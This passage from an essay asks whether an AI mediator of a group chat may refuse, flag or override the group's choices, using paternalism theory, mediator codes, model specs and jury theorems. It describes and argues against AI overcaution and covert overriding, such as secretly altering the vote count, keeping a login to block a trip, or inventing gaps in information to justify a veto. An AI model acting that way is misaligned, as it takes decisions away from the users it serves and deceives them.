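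Arneson also argues that holding people to a commitment they made in advance is not paternalistic, even if they object when the time comes. Dworkin's example is Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast because he expected to give in to the Sirens. Five friends could agree on Monday that the AI should cancel the hut if the avalanche forecast passes a certain level, and it could then cancel on Friday over their protests. If only four agreed, the commitment would give the AI no authority over the fifth.

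Tests designed for assistants with one user don't carry over easily to groups. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of how AI can weaken people's control over their own decisions, distinguishes an AI that reflects values the user has expressed from one that introduces a value the user hasn't endorsed. In the climb case, one friend has endorsed caution and four may have rejected it, so an AI that appeals to caution does both. Attributing the worry to the friend who raised it, if that friend agrees, would at least be more honest than presenting it as the group's own.

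### The climb case and hard paternalism

The people in danger on the climb are the ones who voted for it, so the charge of paternalism fits this case best. Much depends on whether they know what they have chosen. In Mill's famous example, a man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge. Suppose nobody can warn him because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him back to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him cross if he does. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even if he knew.

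Feinberg rejected hard paternalism but accepted a soft version, in which others may prevent someone from harming themselves only if the choice is substantially nonvoluntary, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is. He thought this hardly deserved to be called paternalism, because a choice that comes from ignorance or drugs is not really the person's own. By this standard, the AI may ask whether the four have read the avalanche forecast. If they have read it and still want to go, only hard paternalism would justify refusing for their sake.

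Dworkin draws a related line between mistakes about facts and mistakes about values. What he calls a weak paternalist would restrain someone about to jump out of a window if they expected to float gently down, but not if they were jumping because they believed in being spontaneous. If a group of friends wrongly thinks a loaded slope is stable, the AI can correct them. But if they think a summit is worth some danger, an AI that treats this as a factual mistake is imposing its own values.

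There is a serious case for hard paternalism. *Liberalism and Paternalism* (2005) calls Feinberg's critique of it the most thorough by any liberal philosopher, but the paper's author is less sure of that critique than before. Dworkin has suggested that rational people who know their own weaknesses would agree to some restrictions as a kind of insurance against choices that are "far-reaching, potentially dangerous, and irreversible," as a fatal climb is. But he also expects people to accept such insurance mainly where it protects their ability to make and carry out their own decisions, and few mountaineers seem likely to want insurance that gives their booking assistant a veto.

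The AI's limited knowledge counts against a veto too. Dworkin points out that even if paternalism occasionally does more good than harm, we may be unable to tell when it does, in which case a rule against it is better. An AI that knows the forecast but has never seen these people climb is often in that position. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which discusses AI designed to support human flourishing, leaves open when such a system may resist what users say they want and who has the standing to define flourishing.

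*Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* makes clear that Feinberg's argument was about criminal law, so applying it to an AI assistant extends it. An AI that won't book a hut doesn't threaten anyone with prison, so each refusal needs less justification than a legal ban would. Each refusal still needs some, especially if thousands of other groups will meet the same one.

### The other two cases

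In the access case, an override would protect the fifth colleague from the other four, so the question is about harm to others. For Feinberg, harm in this sense must both set back a person's interests and wrong them, and he holds that genuine consent removes the wrong. The fifth colleague voted against the lodge. They may have accepted the poll as a way of deciding by taking part in it, but that is quite different from agreeing to be excluded.

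The fifth colleague's consent could still change the case. Suppose they write, "Book it, I'd honestly rather stay home." If they mean it, an AI that insists on the hotel for their sake is overruling the person it set out to protect, which is hard paternalism. An assistant that sees itself as a defender of minorities could easily make this mistake.

In the case of the cleaner, the AI would be protecting an outsider who has consented to nothing. Its refusal would be paternalistic only if it refused for the five's own good. Dworkin describes a moral paternalism that restrains people to protect their character, and distinguishes it from legal moralism, which would prohibit conduct simply because it is immoral. An AI that tells the group that lying will make them worse people is appealing to moral paternalism. It doesn't need either idea, since the cleaner may lose her job over something she didn't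 do. The refusal will also sound less preachy if it mentions her and doesn't comment on the five's characters.

### Declining to take part

A refusal need not be an attempt to control what the group does. Shiffrin made this argument about courts, which sometimes decline to enforce "unconscionable" contracts, meaning those with grossly unfair terms. Cornell, in *A Complainant-Oriented Approach to Unconscionability and Contract Law*, describes a home inspection contract that limited the inspector's liability to the $285 fee and required customers to use arbitration that cost $1,350 to begin. The court found the clauses unconscionable. Critics call such rulings paternalistic because they protect adults from their own bad bargains.

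Shiffrin replies that the court may have a different motive, a "self-regarding concern not to facilitate or assist harmful, exploitative, or immoral action." Her example is a person who declines to buy cigarettes for a friend because they don't want to contribute to the friend's illness. They can refuse for this reason even if they expect somebody else to buy the friend more cigarettes, or worse ones. Cornell compares the argument to *Shelley v. Kraemer*, in which the US Supreme Court ruled that courts could not enforce agreements against selling property to people of a certain race. The objection in that case was to the government's role in enforcing the agreements.

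Whether a refusal is paternalistic depends on its motive. Shiffrin imagines A and B asking C to help with a deal that C thinks is unfair to B. C is being paternalistic if C believes that B's consent clears C of any responsibility, but refuses anyway because C wants to protect B. The refusal is not paternalistic if C simply doesn't want to take part in the exploitation.

Spector thinks this pair of examples exposes a weakness, because B consents in both and Shiffrin hasn't explained why consent would clear the helper in one but not the other. For an AI mediator, this objection is more useful than damaging, because it separates the running cases. The climbers have consented to their own danger, so an AI that claims it would be complicit in an accident has a weak excuse for stopping them. The fifth colleague and the cleaner have not consented, and the majority cannot consent for them.

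Spector also shows how little the argument covers. A judge who declines to enforce a loan can say that she is only controlling her own part in it, but a judge who rewrites the interest rate is deciding something that belonged to the borrower and the lender. An AI that says "I won't book the lodge" is like the first judge, and one that books the hotel instead is like the second. Complicity can therefore support a refusal but not reshaping or blocking. It also doesn't require the AI to warn the cleaner about the plan. A warning might be right, but the AI can keep out of the lie without giving one.

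### Does the argument work for an AI?

Unlike the smoker's friend in Shiffrin's example, an AI may have no conscience, in which case its reluctance to take part expresses nobody's scruples. This objection is weaker than it looks, because Shiffrin was defending the conduct of a state, which also has no conscience in the ordinary sense. *Unconscionability as a Sword* describes the refusal of courts to serve as "instruments of inequity and injustice" as a long-settled principle. A developer can adopt a similar principle for its products.

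Developers may, however, call a refusal ethical when they mainly fear bad publicity. Feinberg notes that a law's stated purpose can likewise differ from its real one, and that a penalty of up to thirty years for smoking one marijuana cigarette can hardly express concern for the smoker's health. If an assistant refused to plan climbs but planned equally dangerous motorcycle tours, that inconsistency would be a warning sign.

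An AI without a conscience can't justify some refusals that we might allow a person. A vegetarian secretary could ask not to type the invitations to a hunting weekend, and a considerate employer might agree out of respect for the secretary's scruples. The AI has no scruples of its own, so it can justify refusing only when complying would wrong somebody, as the false accusation clearly would.

Cornell offers a rival explanation of unconscionability that doesn't appeal to conscience. He argues that people who exploit others can lose the standing to complain, even if somebody has broken an obligation to them. In his example, a man in a pub punches you over a remark about a football team, and you punch him back. You may have acted wrongly, but he is in no position to demand an apology. By the same reasoning, five people who planned to frame a cleaner could hardly complain if an AI refused to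 help them, even if it owed the group its help. The climbers have wronged nobody, so they could still complain. This account explains why the five can't complain, but it doesn't by itself show that the AI ought to refuse.

The AI may also be the group's only practical way to do what it wants. Shiffrin's original case had this feature, because only the state can enforce a contract. On her account, a monopoly doesn't change the motive for a refusal, but it does make it easy to disguise a veto as a refusal. Suppose the AI holds the group's only login for booking mountain huts. It can refuse to make the booking and still hand over the login. An AI that merely declines to book has no reason to keep the login, just as the friend who won't buy cigarettes has no reason to hide the smoker's wallet. If the AI keeps the login so that nobody can go, it has blocked the trip, and the climbers can fairly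 call that paternalism.

### Choices that are less than voluntary

Soft paternalism gives an AI more latitude to intervene when a group lacks information or its members feel pressure to agree. For example, the four colleagues may not know about the steps, and the climbers may not have seen the forecast.

Pressure is harder to detect. Arneson imagines a society where everyone would prefer never to be challenged to a duel, but would accept a challenge to preserve their honour. People there may fight duels that nobody wanted, and a ban gives them what they prefer. Mill defended limits on working hours in a similar way, arguing that the law gives effect to workers' own judgement when no individual could act on it alone. A climb could come about like one of Arneson's duels if each of the four wishes nobody had suggested it but would rather go than look timid. Arneson's example doesn't show how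 often this happens among friends, but an AI can check for it in a particular case by holding a secret ballot.

A refusal is a poor remedy for either problem. It doesn't tell the climbers the forecast or let a reluctant friend back out without embarrassment. In Feinberg's example of a suitable remedy, a man agrees to a dangerous proposal while drunk and badly informed, and others may stop the deal for the night. If he agrees again the next morning, sober and fully informed, soft paternalism gives them no further reason to interfere. A flag or a short delay is limited in the same way, because the reason for it disappears once the members know the facts and have thought again.

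But a pause can have the same effect as a veto. If the AI waits until tomorrow to book, the last rooms may be gone. It could avoid this by making a refundable booking now and asking the group to confirm it. Where that isn't possible, flagging the concern is usually better than pausing.

Flagging a concern can also turn into pressure. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well assistants support users' control over their own decisions, deducts 8 points if the assistant makes an important decision for the user or pushes strongly for one option. It deducts 4 for subtle steering, such as biased framing, and 2 for failing to say that the decision is up to the user. The lighter penalty for subtle steering is questionable, since people can argue with open pressure but may not notice a slanted summary. An AI that states the avalanche risk once and says the decision is up to the group would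 avoid all three deductions.

### Can any choice count as uninformed?

Nobody knows everything relevant to a decision. The climbers may have read the forecast but not the accident statistics, or read the statistics without imagining a broken leg at minus ten. An AI that wants to intervene can always find such a gap, and so practise hard paternalism under a milder name. *Liberty-Limiting Principles and Justifications for Law*, a set of lecture notes on Feinberg, lists rock climbing among the activities that a paternalist state might ban. According to the notes, Feinberg also allows us to presume that a choice is nonvoluntary if the risk is unreasonable enough. An AI could use this presumption to argue in a circle, judging the climb foolish, inferring that the friends can't have chosen it freely, and concluding that it may stop them.

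Better definitions may not remove the difficulty. Spector cites the legal scholar Anthony Kronman, who argued that we can't determine from facts alone which kinds of force, fraud or concealment make an agreement involuntary, and that we must first decide what people may fairly do to one another. Most opponents of paternalism rely on Feinberg's way of drawing the line, and *Hard and Soft Paternalism* (2018) examines several alternatives to it.

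Designers can still make the excuse harder to abuse. They could require the AI to tell the group the specific fact it thinks they have missed, and then accept their answer. "The forecast went up to level 4 this morning" meets the requirement, but "you may not have fully considered the risks" does not. Designers could also check whether the AI questions cautious choices as readily as bold ones. Friends who vote to stay in the valley may know just as little about the snow. If the AI never asks them whether they have read the forecast, missing information is probably not its real concern.

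Social pressure is harder to deal with, because the AI can't remove it by supplying a fact and could keep asking people forever whether they are sure. One secret ballot seems a reasonable limit. If the four vote for the climb again, the AI should book the hut.

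## What do existing rules ask of human mediators and of AI models?

Human mediators have long disagreed about what to do when they think an emerging agreement is wrong. The classic exchange appeared in the Vermont Law Review in spring 1981 and concerned environmental mediators, who help developers, public agencies and local groups settle disputes over projects such as dams and power stations.

### Should a mediator answer for the outcome?

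Lawrence Susskind, in *Environmental Mediation and the Accountability Problem* (1981), asked how people could "chastise, sue, or fire" an environmental mediator. In labour disputes, professional bodies enforced their own codes and could withdraw a mediator's accreditation. The parties could sue a mediator who broke the law on procedure, or fire an incompetent one, who would then find it harder to get more work. Environmental mediators faced none of these pressures because no comparable statutes covered them, most worked through ad hoc centres outside the professional codes, and anyone who mediated only once had little to lose by being fired.

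Susskind then questioned the usual measure of success. A labour mediator has done well if both sides like the deal and it lasts. In an environmental dispute, the parties can be pleased with a deal that harms others. They may overlook its effects on groups with no representative at the table, or leave future generations a problem that nobody can undo. Even an informal settlement tends to bind others who are later in a similar position. Susskind also worried about deals that miss possible gains for everyone, because they waste natural resources. He concluded that the mediator's responsibilities should extend beyond satisfying the parties.

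Joseph Stulberg, in *The Theory and Practice of Mediation* (1981), took this to mean that a mediator must ensure that agreements are fair. He objected most to a figure that Susskind had endorsed, the mediator with "clout", who is publicly committed to a particular outcome and has the power to move the parties towards it. His reply runs roughly as follows:

1. Mediation is a voluntary procedure in which a neutral person helps the parties find a solution acceptable to them.
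2. The mediator has no power to impose a decision or to punish anyone for staying away, so the work depends on the parties' willingness to use the mediator.
3. They will use a neutral person in ways they would not use somebody who is committed to a result.
4. Neutrality also disciplines the mediator. Without it, no principle of the office governs what the mediator does, and the parties can't predict it.
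5. Susskind's intervenor therefore has a different job, like that of a police officer, a parent or a regulator. It may be a useful job, but it isn't mediation.

Three decades later, Stulberg (2012) still defended neutrality as what separates a mediator's participation "from that of a bully or a philosopher king". Susskind likewise returned to his earlier concerns in *Building Consensus*, a Boston Review article, asking whether fairness requires proxies for interests that are hard to represent.

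Stulberg wanted mediators to take an active role and described them as catalysts, educators and translators. In his example, a neighbour demands that a "young hoodlum" not play his stereo between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. The mediator turns this into a proposal that the youth may play it every day from 7 a.m. to 11 p.m., which sets the same limits without the insult. An AI mediator's summaries could meet the same standard by softening the wording of a member's objection without weakening its substance. Stulberg's mediator also tells parties when they can't get what they want, but only by explaining that the others won't agree, never by arguing that the demand is undesirable.

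That last technique doesn't work under majority voting because, as Stulberg explains, people negotiate only with those whose cooperation they need. A party who can refuse to sign has some protection even if the mediator has no view about fairness. In the access case, the four colleagues can book the lodge without the fifth colleague's agreement, so a neutral mediator has no bad news to give them. If the AI were mediating in Stulberg's sense, the group couldn't settle on the lodge while the fifth colleague objected. An AI that counts votes and makes bookings is closer to a meeting facilitator, whom Stulberg lists among the intervenors with clout.

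Susskind quotes the labour economist John Dunlop, who said that a union must represent all employees fairly, including those in the minority. A labour mediator can stay neutral partly because the union has that duty. The fifth colleague's employer may have legal duties about disability, which an AI could mention, but in a group of friends usually nobody has such a duty.

Stulberg's point about predictability is still a good one, but an AI can be predictable without being neutral. If a developer publishes a rule that its model won't write false accusations, the model isn't neutral, but every group can know the rule beforehand. Susskind's worry about absent parties applies directly to the cleaner, but accepting it only requires letting the AI decline to write the accusation, not giving it clout.

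### Mediators' codes: stop or withdraw

Professional codes mostly follow Stulberg in leaving the decision to the parties, but they allow the mediator to withdraw. The American Bar Association and two other American professional bodies adopted the current Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators in 2005. The association had already approved the Model Standards of Practice for Family and Divorce Mediation in 2001, which cover disputes where one spouse may have much more power than the other. The European Code of Conduct for Mediators, which is voluntary, dates from 2004.

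| Code | What goes wrong | What the mediator can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Model Standards (2005) | Someone uses the mediation to further criminal conduct, or a participant's behaviour threatens the standards | Take appropriate steps, including postponing, withdrawing from or ending the mediation |
| US family and divorce standards | The participants are about to make an agreement that the mediator reasonably believes is unconscionable | Consider suspending or ending the mediation |
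| European Code | The settlement looks illegal or unenforceable to the mediator | Inform the parties, if appropriate, and possibly end the mediation |

None of these codes lets the mediator impose a better settlement. The 2005 standards require the parties to decide voluntarily, making free and informed choices about both process and outcome. They also forbid mediators from knowingly misrepresenting a material fact. A human mediator who secretly changed the count and presented the hotel as the group's preference would break both rules, however unfair the lodge was. Professional practice therefore supports flagging and refusing, but not secretly changing the outcome.

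Mediators are expected to be cautious even about withdrawing. A European mediator who thinks a settlement is illegal must take into account how competent they are to judge that. The same condition seems sensible for an AI, because it may know the law in general but not which country's law applies or what the contract says. A family mediator who stops should try to limit the inconvenience to the participants.

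The codes fit the three running cases unevenly. They give a mediator no reason to abandon the climbers, who are competent adults choosing a risk. The family standards would matter if the climbers were drunk, because they list impairment by drugs or alcohol among the grounds for stopping a mediation. It is less clear whether the codes cover the fifth colleague's exclusion. "Unconscionable" is a strong word, though it might fit knowingly leaving a disabled colleague out of a work trip. The term is little help to the cleaner, because it describes unfairness between the participants, and the five would be making a deal that suits all of them.

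A false accusation may be defamatory, in which case a European mediator could treat the plan as illegal and stop. Under the 2005 US standards, a mediator could cite criminal conduct only if the lie amounted to a crime, as a false police report might. A mediator would also come close to misrepresenting a fact by drafting the message, but not by sitting by while the five drafted it. The codes were written mainly to protect participants from one another and the process from abuse, so they leave much of Susskind's concern about outsiders unaddressed.

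Children are an exception. The family standards direct the mediator to help parents work out how to promote their children's best interests, though the children are usually not in the room. The mediator gets the parents to consider the children but leaves the arrangements to the parents. An AI could raise an outsider's interests in much the same way. But parents generally care about their children, so this approach may work better with them than with the five, who have already decided what they are willing to do to the cleaner.

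### OpenAI's Model Spec

An AI model's nearest equivalent to a code of conduct is its developer's document describing how it should behave. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec and published a major revision on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions must use judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

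The revision groups the guidance under five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) gives OpenAI's account of them:

- Faithfulness to human intent: the model understands what matters to people and helps them pursue it.
- Harm minimisation: the model respects firm safety boundaries and accounts for the foreseeable consequences of its actions.
- Honesty and transparency: the model is truthful about what it knows, what it does and where it is uncertain.
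- Human agency: the model strengthens people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.
- Care: the model attends to the circumstances of those affected, follows relevant social and professional norms, and does reliable work.

Two of these values, harm minimisation and care, apply to the cleaner, since she is affected and the harm to her is easy to foresee. But the values can conflict, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), and listing them doesn't determine which should take priority. OpenAI settles conflicts between instructions with a chain of command, which Mowshowitz found fundamentally unchanged in the revision.

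In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) set out the levels of authority from highest to lowest:

1. Root rules, which nobody can override in a conversation.
2. System rules, which only OpenAI can set or change.
3. Instructions from developers, the businesses and programmers who build on the models.
4. Instructions from users.
5. Guidelines, which give way even to hints from context.

Suppose a travel company builds a booking assistant on one of these models. The company is then the developer, and its instructions are supposed to outrank those of all five colleagues together, within OpenAI's limits. The 2005 standards for human mediators, by contrast, warn against letting pressure from outside organisations undermine the parties' own decision.

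The chain also determines how much the AI may do for the cleaner. Users can explicitly override any default set at their own level, so a default in favour of considerate behaviour won't stop five people who insist. She needs the protection of a higher-level rule. The 2025 root rules are mostly prohibitions, such as those against causing direct physical harm or breaking the law, and Mowshowitz reports that the revision puts more emphasis on applicable laws and private information. If the accusation is unlawful, the model can refuse on grounds that the group can't override. If a group's plan is lawful but mean, the group's wishes will usually carry more authority than the model's objections.

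OpenAI defends this restraint on grounds similar to those for majority authority. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI's goal is to benefit humanity, but that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. If models chose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions on a vast scale. This is a good argument against letting a model veto every choice it objects to. But OpenAI still makes some moral decisions, because someone at the company has to decide which harms warrant a rule that users can't override.

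### Raising what people overlooked

The revised Spec gives the model considerable freedom to raise concerns rather than simply obey or refuse. According to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, a model that follows instructions only literally fails people in cases they didn't anticipate, while one that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism by substituting its judgement for theirs. OpenAI instead wants the model to consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think again. For example, the model can point out that someone about to send an angry email might regret it. But it must not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

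In the access case, this means the AI should tell the four about the steps and let them choose, even if it correctly predicts that they would switch to the hotel once they knew. A separate rule supports the same conclusion. According to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from the German technology site KIberblick, preferences that the model has inferred from context must never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level.

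Flagging a concern can still go wrong if the AI moralizes. In an example from OpenAI's March article, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model first demands an ethical justification. By that standard, the AI in the access case can point out that the lodge has six steps and no ramp, and let the colleagues say whether that is unfair, at least until it has heard their answer.

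None of this helps much in the cleaner's case, because the five already know the consequences. In the email example, the person making the decision is also the one who might regret it, but the five may never regret blaming the cleaner. Mowshowitz's main complaint about the revision is that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so a model can't learn from them what to do in hard cases. A group that has thought carefully and still wants to do something lawful and unkind would be one of those hard cases.

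All of this describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026).

### Several users with equal authority

The chain of command ranks instructions by kind, and all the members of a group chat give the same kind. In the 2025 version, when two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one supersedes the earlier one. This makes sense for one person, who may have changed their mind, but it is a poor way to combine several people's preferences. Suppose four colleagues ask the AI to book the lodge, and the fifth then writes, "Book the hotel instead." On a literal reading of the rule, the AI should follow the fifth person's request until one of the other four asks for the lodge again.

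A model following the Spec wouldn't apply the rule so literally, because the Spec also requires it to follow the spirit of its instructions. It would still need some other rule, and Newsroom America's and KIberblick's accounts of the 2026 revision describe new guidance on context, oversight and human agency but no method for weighing one user against another. A developer can provide a rule so that the AI doesn't have to improvise. If the company that builds the booking assistant instructs it to book only what a majority has confirmed, that instruction outranks every individual message. The company could also instruct the assistant to check access needs before any booking, which would give the fifth colleague protection that the other four couldn't vote away.

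The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude goes a little further on groups. A business that deploys Claude can tell it how to prioritise several users. For example, one person might have authority over a project's design and another over its resources. Anthropic compares this to how complex organisations work. It suits an office, where somebody is usually in charge of the travel budget, but not a group of equals such as five friends planning a climb, where a majority matters most.

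Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) observe in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that companies around the world have begun publishing model specs, but little independent guidance exists on how to write them. A developer that wanted a rule for groups would have to work out for itself when a vote is final, who may reopen it, and whether a member's private objection counts.

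### What an AI can borrow from human practice

Withdrawal is the option that carries over most easily from human mediators to AI models. A human mediator generally has to leave the whole case, while an AI helping a group plan a trip can decline to write one message and keep working on the rest of the plan. But a human mediator who withdraws may lose a fee and weeks of work, and so has reason to do so only in serious cases. An AI loses nothing by declining, so its designers have to build in that restraint.

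The disclosure requirement for human mediators also carries over to an AI, which has more to disclose. Under the 2005 standards, mediators must reveal conflicts of interest, and the parties can then usually agree to keep the mediator. An AI could tell a group which aggregation rule it is using and whose instructions it follows. Members may not find out otherwise, because users may not be aware of developer or system messages, as OpenAI notes in the 2025 Spec. According to KIberblick, the revised Spec does require the model to answer questions about its use of context fully and correctly, which helps a dissenter who thinks to ask.

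The AI also has to keep some things private. A human mediator who meets one party alone can't pass on what they learn without that person's consent. The revised Spec has a similar principle, and KIberblick gives the Spec's example of a woman who once told the model she was pregnant. The model must not reveal this when it drafts a message to her colleagues. If one of the climbers has told the AI privately about a heart condition, the AI can't give that as its reason for warning the group. It can speak to the climber alone, or ask everyone whether they are fit enough for the route, though a pointed question might give the secret away.

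Human mediators explain the procedure at the start and get the parties to agree to it. An AI could do this in a short opening message: "I'll recommend the place with the highest total. If that place would exclude someone, I'll say so once. I won't write anything untrue about anyone." A group that accepts these terms can't reasonably be surprised when the AI points out an exclusion or refuses to write something untrue. Members who join later need to see the terms too. The group's consent can support the AI's refusal to write something untrue about the cleaner, but the group can't waive that refusal, because she never agreed to anything.

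Other safeguards depend on the mediator being a person. An accrediting body can discipline a mediator, and losing accreditation affects that mediator's later work. A model has no licence or livelihood to lose and cannot be sued, so a group member with a complaint has to pursue the developer or the company that deployed it. Few people will do that over a spoiled weekend, for example. In 1981, Susskind described the same lack of pressure on environmental mediators. With AI mediators, any pressure has to be put on the companies, through published rules, records of what the AI did, and somewhere to complain.

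An AI mediator is also harder to replace. When a human mediator withdraws, the parties can look for another, who may see the matter differently. A second copy of the same model will probably reach the same judgement as the first, and an office often provides only one assistant, so the group's alternative is to continue without any AI. An AI that withdraws should therefore hand over the ratings, notes and other work the members need to carry on, much as family mediators should limit the inconvenience when they stop. It can do that for the five without drafting the lie for them.

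## Is the AI's moral judgement better than the group's?

An AI mediator that objects to a group's choice may be mistaken. Suppose five people and an AI each form a view on whether a plan is acceptable, and the AI disagrees with most of the five. Which side is more likely to be right depends on how accurate each of them usually is and how often they make the same mistakes. Mathematicians have studied this problem since the eighteenth century, mostly with juries in mind.

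### How much should each opinion count?

Condorcet proved the jury theorem in 1785. Suppose voters choose between two options, one of which is correct, and each voter has the same chance p of picking it, independently of the others. If p is above one half, a larger group is more likely to reach a correct majority, and that probability approaches 100% as the group grows. If p is below one half, a larger group is less likely to reach one. Five people who are each right 65% of the time produce a correct majority 76% of the time, and 25 such people do so 94% of the time. Five people who are each right 45% of the time produce one 41% of the time.

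Equal votes waste information when some voters are better judges than others. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, looked for the best rule for people who share a goal but differ in ability. The answer is a weighted majority in which each vote counts as

w = log(p / (1 − p)).

Someone who is right half the time gets a weight of 0, because their vote carries no information. Someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their vote counts as evidence for the other side. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give the example of a group with two members who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. Following one of the two best members gives the right answer 90% of the time, compared with 87.7% for a simple majority and 92.7% for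 the weighted vote. In the weighted vote, the two best members decide when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't.

Suppose a group has five members who are each right 65% of the time and an AI that is right 85% of the time. With natural logarithms, each member's weight is 0.62 and the AI's is 1.73, so the AI counts for nearly three people. If three members think a plan is acceptable, while two members and the AI think it is wrong, the majority's weights add up to 1.86 and the other side's to 2.97, so the AI's side should prevail. If d is the majority's total minus the other side's, the chance that the majority is right is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), which here is about 25%.

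If four members back the plan, they have 2.48 against 2.35, so the AI should yield, but the margin is narrow. The table also includes the case where only the AI opposes the plan.

| Members' vote | Chance the majority is right if the AI sides against it | Accuracy the AI would need to draw level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 to 2 | 25% | 65% |
| 4 to 1 | 53% | 86.5% |
| 5 to 0 | 80% | 95.7% |

The best rule for this group is therefore to follow the AI unless at least four members disagree with it. That rule gives the right answer 87% of the time, only slightly better than the AI alone. But if the AI were right 75% of the time instead of 85%, it would do a little worse alone than the five members voting without it. When four members disagree with the AI and one agrees, an increase in its accuracy from 85% to 87% would be enough to make following it the better choice, and nobody could measure a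 difference that small for moral judgements about group plans.

The formula also assumes that the two answers are equally likely before anyone votes. Most plans that groups bring to an assistant are harmless. If 19 out of 20 such plans are acceptable, then even after a 3 to 2 vote with the AI on the losing side, the chance that the plan is acceptable is 86%. An AI that ignores how common acceptable plans are will object far too often. A small chance of a serious wrong may still justify a flag, so the probability alone doesn't determine what the AI should do.

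### Shared mistakes

In a group chat, people's errors are rarely independent. The four colleagues may all have looked at the same photographs of the lodge, none of which showed the steps. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, a secret ballot stops votes from influencing one another but doesn't remove common causes such as shared evidence. Because of these common causes, if one person is wrong, the others are usually more likely to be wrong too.

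Shapley and Grofman suggest sorting voters whose errors are correlated into blocs and weighing each bloc as one voter. If three of the four in the 4 to 1 case simply agreed with whoever posted first, the four votes carry the information of one, and the chance that the majority is right falls from 53% to 15%.

The AI's opinion can overlap with a member's as well. If the dissenter wrote a persuasive message and the AI's objection only repeats it, the two should count as one opinion, which raises the majority's chance to 68%. So before giving the AI's view extra weight, a designer would want to know whether the AI noticed the problem itself or picked it up from the chat.

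When several frontier models agree on a moral question, their agreement may be little stronger as evidence than one model's judgement. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compared models' moral judgements with those of human annotators and reports that the frontier models clustered together even more tightly than the humans did.

### What would the right answer be?

Nitzan and Paroush assumed that everyone in the group has the same goal. Jurors fit this assumption fairly well, since they are all trying to decide whether the defendant is guilty. But the colleagues in the access case were saying where they would like to stay. Their votes for the lodge are good evidence that it is pleasant and almost no evidence that leaving a colleague outside is fair, so their weight on the question of fairness is close to 0.

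The same is true of the 5 to 0 vote to blame the cleaner. Under the formula, the vote would be strong support for the plan if each member had judged the plan right. They probably judged it convenient, and most would admit in private that it is wrong. An AI can therefore be justified in disagreeing with all five, without being a better moral judge than any of them, if it notices that they voted on a different question. To learn their moral views, it would have to ask the moral question directly, for instance whether it's fair to book a place that one of them can't enter.

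Sometimes people do vote on the moral question and still disagree. Sceptics doubt that such a vote can be correct or incorrect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that jury theorems need only a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on the vote itself. Moral facts that a society constructed before the vote would meet this requirement. The theorems can therefore apply to moral questions in principle, but if people disagree about the standard, they will also disagree about anyone's accuracy, and nobody can put a number on p, the probability that a voter is correct.

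Researchers usually deal with this by treating the majority opinion of human raters as the correct answer. A high score then shows that a model agrees with most people, not that it judges better than they do. But it can also show that the model reliably predicts what uninvolved people would think, which is more useful for a mediator. The raters, unlike the five, had nothing to gain from the cleaner's dismissal, so a model that predicts their views can correct a group that is judging its own case, even if it has no more moral insight than the raters.

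Another approach is to ask people to rate a model's advice. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, people preferred GPT-4o's moral advice to that of ethics experts. This measures how convincing the advice is, and in a group, convincing but wrong advice would be worse than obviously bad advice.

### How steady are models' moral judgements?

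If a model gives opposite verdicts on the same plan when someone rewords the question, it can't be right both times. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that this happens often. They gave GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and 285 people from a representative US sample the same 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, and 9 collective action problems, such as whether to save water in a drought. The models were more altruistic than the people in the collective action problems, but in the dilemmas they had a stronger bias than people towards doing nothing (omission bias).

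The models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, describes follow-up experiments, one with 474 new participants and reworded dilemmas and another with everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum. Both biases persisted in the models, while people's answers stayed fairly stable. An AI mediator with this bias might answer "no" both when instructed to judge whether booking the lodge is acceptable and when instructed to judge whether it is wrong, so the wording of its instructions would determine whether it objects or makes the booking.

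The effect of omission bias on a mediator is harder to predict, because both refusing to book (doing nothing for the group) and carrying out the vote (not interfering) can look like inaction. Much may depend on which one the system's instructions describe as the default. The bias seems to come from the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot, since the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed it strongly and the version without that training did not.

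Even smaller changes can affect a model's moral judgements. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers. They concluded that some earlier findings about models' moral views don't hold up. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) kept the conflict the same but varied how the narrator told it and how the researchers asked for a verdict, and both could affect whom the model blamed. In a group chat, the majority usually writes more of the account the AI reads, so the way they tell it could sway the AI's judgement.

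Most of the models in these studies are one or more generations old, and newer ones may be more consistent. A developer can easily test this by asking the same question in several forms. If the AI's verdict changes with the wording, its effective accuracy on that case is close to chance, and it has little justification for overriding the group.

### The kidney study

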